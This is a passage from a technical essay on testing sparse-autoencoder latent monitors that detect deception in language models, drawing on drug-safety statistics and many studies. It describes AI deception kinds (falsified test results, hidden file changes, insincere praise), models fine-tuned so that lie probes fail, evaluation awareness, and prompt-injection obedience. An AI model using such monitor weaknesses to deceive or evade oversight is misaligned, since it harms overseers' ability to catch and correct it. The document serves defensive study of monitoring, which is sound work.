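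Negative controls can also expose masking. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, a study of drugs that may cause bone tissue to die, used 34 control drugs that should have had odds ratios near 1. Their median was 0.16. Removing two groups of heavily reported drugs raised it to 0.38, and removing a third group raised it to 0.44. Removing the obvious sources of masking may therefore only partly correct it. In the example with fiction, if the latent fired at the usual 0.3% on a harmless type of task, the ratio for that task would be about 0.08, and the developer should see from this that something in the baseline is wrong.

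### Studies that compare sets of text

Researchers already use latents to compare sets of text, but usually with fewer safeguards than drug-safety analysts would want. Shi and colleagues use their constant to keep small counts from distorting a ranking of 16,384 latents, but the main text of their paper includes no significance test or correction for multiple testing.

Two other checks give good evidence that the selected latents track safety as a set, but they don't validate each latent. GPT-4o rated the 100 top-ranked latents as clearly more relevant to safety than 100 random ones. Reversing the labels on 5% of the training pairs, chosen using the selected latents, lowered the smaller reward model's score on a safety benchmark from 92.3 to 71.8, while reversing a random 5% left it at 92.8. However, the top-ranked latent has a score of +0.59, meaning it was more active on the preferred responses,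 yet GPT-4o described it as detecting content that promotes harm. It may respond to the subject of harm, which refusals also mention.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, come closest to the comparison of model versions. They ran texts from different models through one "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and an SAE with 65,536 latents. For each latent, they took the share of documents in which it fired and subtracted the highest share among the other models, which is the strictest of the three baselines above. They relabelled the 200 latents with the largest differences, had a language model condense the labels into at most ten hypotheses, and had a language model judge check every response for each hypothesis.

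On 1,000 chat prompts, the judge confirmed that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous requests 20 percentage points more often than nine other models. The method also detected that Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to coding problems showed structured thinking 19 points more often when a prompt told the model it was being evaluated.

Using the same prompts for every model and checking the results with a judge are sensible precautions. The judge also gets around feature splitting to some extent, because it looks for the whole concept rather than a single latent. But a concept reaches the judge only if its latents are among the top 200, and Jiang and colleagues rank latents by the raw difference in frequency. The eight latents in the worked example differ by only 0.04 percentage points each, so changes in style of 20 points or more would keep them out of the top 200. Even as a group, they would fire only about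 six times in 1,000 transcripts, compared with three. Jiang and colleagues also name feature absorption as a weakness of their method.

The most complete set of safeguards comes from a biology paper, *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026), which describes a search through 16,384 latents of an SAE for a protein model. The researchers counted the sequences in which each latent fired and calculated a $z$-score for the difference between two sets. For 64 against 32, their formula gives $z = 3.3$, the same as the formula above. They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a limit of 0.001 instead of 0.05, required a minimum odds ratio, and dropped latents that fired in fewer than 5% of the positive sequences.

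| Study | What it compares | Correction for many tests | Protection against small counts | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Total output | None in the main text | Constant in the score | Ratings and retraining |
| Jiang and colleagues | Share of documents | None in the ranking | None in the ranking | Judge reads every response |
| *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* | Share of sequences | Benjamini–Hochberg | Must fire in 5% of sequences | Minimum odds ratio |

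A minimum of 5% would be useless for deception, since the group in the example fires in 0.64% of transcripts. A low minimum number of transcripts, like the three-report minimum in drug safety, would suit a rare concept better. All three studies scored latents one at a time. So did the study that found 43 latents for concealment, which used a Bonferroni correction. None of them tested groups chosen in advance, so the group's advantage in the worked example has been shown only by arithmetic and still needs to be tested on real transcripts.

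### When the model's own activations change

Jiang and colleagues' reader model receives only the text. If a new version plans something that its text doesn't reveal, there is little in the text to make the reader's latents fire. To detect the plan, the developer has to examine each version's own activations, and the comparison then also depends on how the SAE handles those activations.

According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Anthropic found that latents related to evaluations fired more often as the post-training of Claude Sonnet 4.5 went on, while the model also became more aware of being tested. An increase like this could in principle come from the model or from the SAE. An SAE trained on an early version of the model may fit a later one less well, and that alone could make its latents fire more or less often. Control latents would help here too, because a poor fit should change how often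 many of them fire.

Retraining the SAE for the new version improves the fit but may change the latents. In preliminary work, *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues instead took an SAE trained on the original model and trained it further after fine-tuning the model, so that they could follow how the SAE's latents changed. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends crosscoders to models with different architectures.

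A crosscoder's training can also create apparent differences between two models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that one form of the training penalty encouraged latents that belonged to only one of the two models, while another form produced none in the same experiment. A developer who found a "deception" latent only in the new version would need to rule out this explanation before concluding that the model itself had changed.

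If each version has its own SAE, the developer has to match the latents before comparing their counts. Matching them one to one fails when a latent in the old SAE has split into three in the new one. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proposes a transport plan, which divides each latent's weight among its counterparts in the other SAE with the least total mismatch. If a latent had split evenly into three, a third of its weight could go to each. The developer could use the plan to help choose which new latents should replace an old group in a monitor, then compare the two groups' counts on the same transcripts.

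## Testing a monitor for dilution

To find out whether a group of latents catches deception that its best single latent misses, a developer can run several monitors on the same labelled transcripts, set them to the same false-alarm rate, and compare their recall for each kind of deception. In this invented example, the false-alarm rate is 1% and every kind has the same number of cases:

| Kind of deception | Single latent | Group | Linear probe | Text classifier |
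|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden changes to files | 85% | 85% | 90% | 80% |
| Falsified test results | 15% | 70% | 75% | 40% |
| Insincere praise | 10% | 15% | 70% | 65% |
| False claims about its own abilities | 5% | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| Average | 29% | 45% | 61% | 61% |

Dilution would explain why the single latent misses cases of falsified test results, because the group recovers most of them. For insincere praise, the probe does well and the group doesn't, so either the group lacks the right latents or the SAE has lost the information. For false claims about the model's abilities, even the probe fails. Another layer or better training examples might help, but regrouping the latents probably won't.

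The probe and the text classifier have the same average recall, but the probe's recall on its worst kind of dangerous cognition is 10%, while the text classifier's recall on its own worst kind is 40%. The developer should therefore report recall on the worst kind along with the average.

### Building the reference set

Positive cases should vary in kind, language and setting, since a latent may cover some of each and miss the rest. Four kinds, five languages and three settings (say coding, customer service and research) make 60 combinations. Five cases of each combination make 300 positives, which gives 75 per kind, 60 per language and 100 per setting. Five cases are too few to measure recall on a single combination, such as falsified test results in Hindi coding sessions, but they can expose a total failure. A monitor with 80% recall on that combination would miss all five only 0.03% of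 the time.

The set should also separate lies by how they arose. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a detector that separated instructed lies from truthful responses almost perfectly, but flagged only 9% of the lies that a smaller Llama model told without instruction and 2% of those from a larger one. Only 122 of the larger model's 2,928 deceptive responses were spontaneous, so a detector that caught every instructed lie and 2% of the spontaneous ones would still have an overall recall of about 96%. The researchers caution that the lies it missed were subtle. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (September 2026) makes the same separation and also distinguishes fabrication from omission, because earlier work had found that models can represent types of deception differently.

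A test set's labels need checking too. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) counts a statement as a lie only if the model believes it is false. Cooney and colleagues examined an existing test set in which Llama 3.3 70B answers multiple-choice questions under pressure to avoid causing harm. An automated check disagreed with the answer marked as correct in 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. If the check was always right and none of those 34% were lies, a perfect detector would appear to have a recall of only 66%. For their own prompted test set, Cooney and colleagues kept only questions the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt.

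Artificial data avoid the labelling problem, so developers can use them to try out the test. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides artificial activations built from 16,384 known concepts, some arranged in hierarchies, and scores each latent's precision and recall against the concept it matches best. A developer could pick a parent concept and check whether the procedure for choosing a group of latents finds the ones that have absorbed parts of it. Success would show that the procedure can work, but not that it works for deception, because nobody knows how closely deception resembles the artificial concepts.

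Negative cases should include honest transcripts of the same tasks, harmless texts about deception, and a large sample of ordinary traffic. Cooney and colleagues add a control for models trained to keep a secret. They ask a model that hides its knowledge of the user's gender whether it knows the user's age or hair colour. These questions have the same form as the ones that produce lies, so a monitor can't do well by detecting the form alone.

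Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) built another useful set of negatives in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. They had a language model replace one or two words in 236 harmless instructions with violent or criminal-sounding ones, giving requests such as "Create a 3-step plan to assassinate procrastination." A second model checked that each request was still harmless and still asked for the same thing. For a deception monitor, the equivalent might be a request to "cheat" at solitaire or to "fake" a marble finish on a wall.

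### Uneven recall in a real test

The closest existing test by kind of lie comes from Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They trained one logistic regression on the raw activations of Gemma 2 27B and another on the outputs of an SAE with 131,072 latents, using the same 1,000 examples. They then tested both on four kinds of lie:

| The model | Recall, raw | Recall, latents | AUC, raw | AUC, latents |
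|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows an instruction to mislead the user about itself | 93% | 86% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 22% | 11% | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Gives a wrong answer in a harmful context | 32% | 29% | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Denies having hazardous knowledge | 32% | 13% | 0.35 | 0.31 |

Both classifiers had high recall on the first kind and low recall on the others. The researchers used a default threshold instead of a fixed false-alarm rate, so the 93% may come partly from flagging many honest answers. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, and a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. By AUC, neither classifier worked on the last three kinds, and on the last one both tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

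Some of the missing information was available in the activations after Moustafa and colleagues asked the model whether its last response had been deceptive. Separate probes trained on those activations for each kind of deception had AUCs from 0.61 to 0.92. More varied training examples weren't enough to recover this information, though. A mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was not the best training set for any of the four kinds. Both classifiers could use every latent or every number in the activation, so these results don't show how well a small, hand-picked group of latents would do.

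### Leaving out whole kinds

A developer who chooses latents using every kind of dangerous cognition in the reference set learns only how well the monitor handles kinds that somebody thought of. To estimate its recall on an unforeseen kind, the developer can leave out one kind, such as falsified test results, choose the latents and their weights from the others, and test the monitor on the omitted kind. Repeating this for each kind shows where the monitor's recall depends on having examples of that kind.

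*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used the same procedure with datasets in place of kinds. The classifiers had to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones in 18 datasets. A linear probe had an AUC of 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when Fomin left each test dataset out of training. A classifier on SAE latents had an AUC of 0.838 in the harder test, although it used a slightly earlier layer than the probe.

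The drop occurs because classifiers learn to recognise the dataset. If every email in the training data is harmless, for example, a latent for email formatting becomes evidence of harmlessness. To find such latents, Fomin compares a latent's weight $w_j$ in the full classifier with its weight $w_j^{(-i)}$ when dataset $i$ is missing, and takes the lowest ratio:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

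If a latent's weight falls from 2.0 to 0.4 when one dataset is missing, $r_j$ is 0.2, and the latent's value depends heavily on that dataset. Between 28% and 44% of the top latents were such shortcuts.

The ratio is harder to interpret when a concept is split across several latents. A latent that fires only on falsified test results will lose its weight when the developer leaves out examples of that kind, as a useful member of the group should. To distinguish it from a shortcut, the developer can collect each kind of example from at least two independent sources and leave out one source at a time. A real latent for falsified test results should keep most of its weight as long as one source of them remains.

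A monitor's test results can depend more on which data is left out of training than on which monitor is used. *Latent Undertow* (2026) tested probes on 29 datasets, and the best probe's average AUC fell from 0.998 to 0.918 on unseen datasets. Accuracy varied between those datasets with a standard deviation of 25 to 30 percentage points, compared with about one point in the ordinary test. Leaving out only one kind of data could therefore make almost any monitor look excellent or useless, so the developer should leave out each kind in turn.

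### Setting one false-alarm rate

To compare monitors fairly, the developer sets each threshold on one collection of harmless transcripts and measures the false-alarm rate on another. The threshold has to be calculated from the same kind of score that the monitor will use. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code for a well-known deception probe set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judged each response by its average score. When they corrected this, recall on a set of role-playing lies fell from 96% to 73.2%.

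Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates how many harmless cases a threshold requires. For 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$, the number of independent cases must be at least

$$m = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

This gives 59 harmless cases for a rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. With only that many cases, the threshold has to be their highest score, which may leave the monitor with little recall. Larger samples allow a lower threshold at the same confidence. One of Gao's tests had only 23 harmless cases, too few even for a rate of 10%, so Gao set no threshold.

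Another of Gao's tests shows why the AUC can't replace this step. The monitor predicted whether an AI agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in the data it read. Its AUC was 0.92, yet at a threshold meant for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 positive cases. Thresholds meant for 10% false alarms produced 18.7% to 20.0% on the test data. Gao calls the test insufficient because it fell short of the planned minimum of 40 positive cases, but a monitor with any useful recall would be unlikely to miss all 38 by chance.

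All the monitors should also learn from the same labelled examples. A word-count classifier is a good minimum baseline for the text-based comparison, and a language model that reads the transcript is a more demanding one. A group of latents that can't outperform the word-count classifier may be detecting little more than vocabulary.

### A comparison of 38 harm monitors

In October 2026 Mishra and colleagues published a comparison that a test of grouped monitors could copy. They tested 38 "readers", methods that turn a model's hidden states into a harm score, on 15 language models. None of the readers uses SAE latents, and the task was to detect harmful requests, so the results don't show whether grouping latents works. The best-known reader, confusingly named Latent Guard, compares a prompt's activations with the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts.

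The test set had 1,712 harmful prompts and 536 harmless ones, with wording that suggested the opposite. For instance, a harmful request might come with a respectable justification. The researchers also treated each model's refusals as a detector. The median model refused 32.1% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. For each model, the researchers set every reader's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model had refused.

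| Detector | Harmful prompts caught (median) |
|---|---|
| Latent Guard, end of the request | 22.5% |
| Word-count classifier | 23.9% |
| Linear probe, end of the request | 31.5% |
| The model's own refusal | 32.1% |
| Classifier on sentence embeddings | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier | 39.5% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 43.9% |
| A commercial model that reads the prompt | 66.8% |

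Every activation monitor had an AUC of at least 0.998 on familiar prompts, so testing on those alone would not have helped choose between them. A linear probe at the end of the request caught about as many of the reworded prompts as a classifier that saw only the text.

Latent Guard did better when it read the activations just before the reply, and it beat the model's own refusal in 12 of the 15 models. To find out why, the researchers looked at prompts that one model refused and another answered. A score that reflects only the request can't match both decisions. Scores read just before the reply tended to match each model's decision, as did the scores from every reader that clearly beat the refusals. These readers were largely measuring how close the model was to refusing.

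Part of their advantage also arose because the researchers counted refusals by looking for stock phrases. A language model reviewed 135 replies that this method had counted as answers and classified only 13 as giving harmful help. Most of the others were partial or toned-down answers, or refusals in different words.

A test of deception monitors needs a similar behavioural baseline. The simplest is to ask the model afterwards whether it lied. If a grouped monitor catches only the lies the model would admit to when asked, it adds little except speed.

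The mix of harmless prompts also mattered. When the threshold was set using only harmless instructions that sound alarming, the linear probe caught 47 percentage points more harmful prompts than the models' refusals did. At that threshold, it also flagged 59% of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, while the models refused only 4% of them. Developers should therefore report the false-alarm rate for each type of harmless prompt, because a good overall rate can depend on which types are common in the test set.

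### What a few cases can establish

The thresholds in that study depended on about 24 flagged harmless prompts per model. With so few, the false-alarm rate on new prompts of the same type could plausibly be between 3% and 7%. Mishra and colleagues list this as a limitation.

Recall is usually harder to pin down, because positives are scarcer. If a monitor misses none of $n$ independent cases, the highest miss rate that is still consistent with this result at 95% confidence is

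$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If a monitor misses none of 60 test cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%. With 20 cases it could be as high as 14%, and lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 cases without a miss. The cases have to be independent, so 60 rewordings of one lie may provide hardly more information than the original.

The worst kind's recall is especially uncertain because it is the lowest of several noisy figures. If a monitor's true recall is 80% for each of ten kinds and the developer tests 20 cases of each, there is about a 60% chance that at least one kind will show a recall of 65% or lower. The developer should collect new cases of the worst kind and test again before concluding that the monitor has a gap.

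Looking at the cases where two monitors disagree helps in comparing them. Suppose that out of 60 lies, the group catches 9 that the single latent misses, and the single latent catches 2 that the group misses. The group's recall is about 12 points higher. But if the two monitors were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 2 would occur 6.5% of the time. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur 1.3% of the time, so it would be much better evidence for the group.

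### Measures from drug safety

The European Medicines Agency judges a screening system by its sensitivity (recall), its precision and the time it takes to produce a first signal. Studies of monitors rarely report time to first signal. For a single transcript, they could report whether the alarm comes before the model deletes the file or only after it has reported success. When comparing model versions, they could report how many transcripts are needed to detect a difference. In the earlier example, a group of eight latents fired in 64 new transcripts and 32 old ones per 10,000. The group would typically reach the usual 5% significance limit after about 3,600 transcripts per version, while one of its latents alone would need about 29,000.

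The agency warns that all three measures depend on the reference set and change as reports accumulate. It recommends using them to compare methods on the same database at the same time. By the same reasoning, a monitor with 80% recall on a developer's own reference set won't necessarily have 80% recall in use, but comparing two monitors' recall on that set can show which is better on those cases. The agency also advises checking the parts of a system as well as the whole. For a group of latents, the developer can remove each latent in turn, reset the threshold, and see whether recall falls for any kind of case.

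### Whether a short priority list helps

Some events are so often caused by medicines that a single report is worth reading. The European Medicines Agency keeps a short list of 62 preferred terms for these "designated medical events" and recommends showing them to assessors regardless of the statistical results, as a safety net. A monitor could have a similar list of latents, such as those for forging a user's approval or switching off a log, and send a reviewer every transcript in which one fires.

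The evidence that the drug list speeds up the communication of safety signals is weak. Researchers compared 4,520 signals communicated between 1986 and 2020, of which 919 concerned events on the list. Signals for listed events were based on a median of 15 reports, against 20 for other events, but both groups took a median of about nine years from the first report to communication. The researchers concluded that the list may not be having its intended effect. However, many of these signals date from long before the agency's 2017 guideline, and listed events may be harder or easier to confirm than others, so we can't tell from this comparison what would have happened without the list.

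Listed events with well-documented reports took a median of only two years. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a reviewer of a flagged transcript may also need its context, such as the files and test logs involved.

A developer can test a priority list more directly than drug regulators can test theirs. The developer mixes known cases into a set of traffic and has two teams review the same number of transcripts from it. One team gets only transcripts chosen by the ordinary threshold. The other starts with any transcripts on which a priority latent fired, then gets transcripts chosen by the threshold. The list helps if the second team finds more of the serious cases without missing many of the others. The added workload is easy to estimate beforehand. For example, ten latents that each fire on one harmless transcript in 100,000 would add about 100 reviews per million transcripts.

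### When to repeat the test

The European Medicines Agency calls for periodic reassessment because databases change in size and in their mix of medicines. Monitors need it for more reasons:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New SAE, or more training of the old one | Choice of latents, thresholds and the full comparison |
| New model version, same SAE | Thresholds and the full comparison, on both stored and new transcripts |
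| New customers, languages or longer transcripts | False-alarm rate on recent traffic, and recall for any new language or setting |
| No known change | Full comparison at fixed intervals, with some new cases |

After a model update, running stored transcripts through the new version shows whether the latents still respond to the same text. Testing whether the monitor can still catch the model's current lies requires collecting new ones from that version. If recall falls only on the new lies, the model's behaviour has probably changed more than its representation of the old cases.

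Retraining the monitor may not restore its recall. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models to hide various behaviours and trained new probes on each altered model. One type of probe had a median balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of honest cases it passes; guessing gives 0.50) of 0.85 on prompted lies but only 0.52 on fine-tuned ones. Another type fell from 0.81 to 0.65. This second type scored 0.85 when a prompt, rather than fine-tuning, produced one of the same behaviours, which suggests that the fine-tuning itself made the lies harder to detect.

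Retraining the probe isn't always necessary. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, a probe retrained on the altered model's activations missed about as many lies as the original.

### Results that would count against grouping

Before the test, the developer should write down which results would count against the group. The clearest would be that, at the same false-alarm rate, the group does no better than its best latent on the kinds of dangerous cognition that this latent mostly misses. The 459-trial check by Proestel and colleagues couldn't have produced this result because it included no single terms.

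A group of latents might also outperform the single latent on the kinds of dangerous cognition used to choose the group, but not on kinds left out. The group could still be useful for the kinds used to choose it, but the developer would have no reason to expect it to catch others. If a random group of the same size, drawn from latents that fire about as often, does equally well, the careful selection has not improved the monitor.

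Finally, the group may beat the single latent and still be unnecessary because a probe does better. The developer can test this by running the probe alone with the whole false-alarm allowance of 1%, then running the probe and the group together with 0.5% each and raising an alarm when either fires. If the pair catches no more lies than the probe alone for any kind of lie, the group isn't worth running as an alarm.
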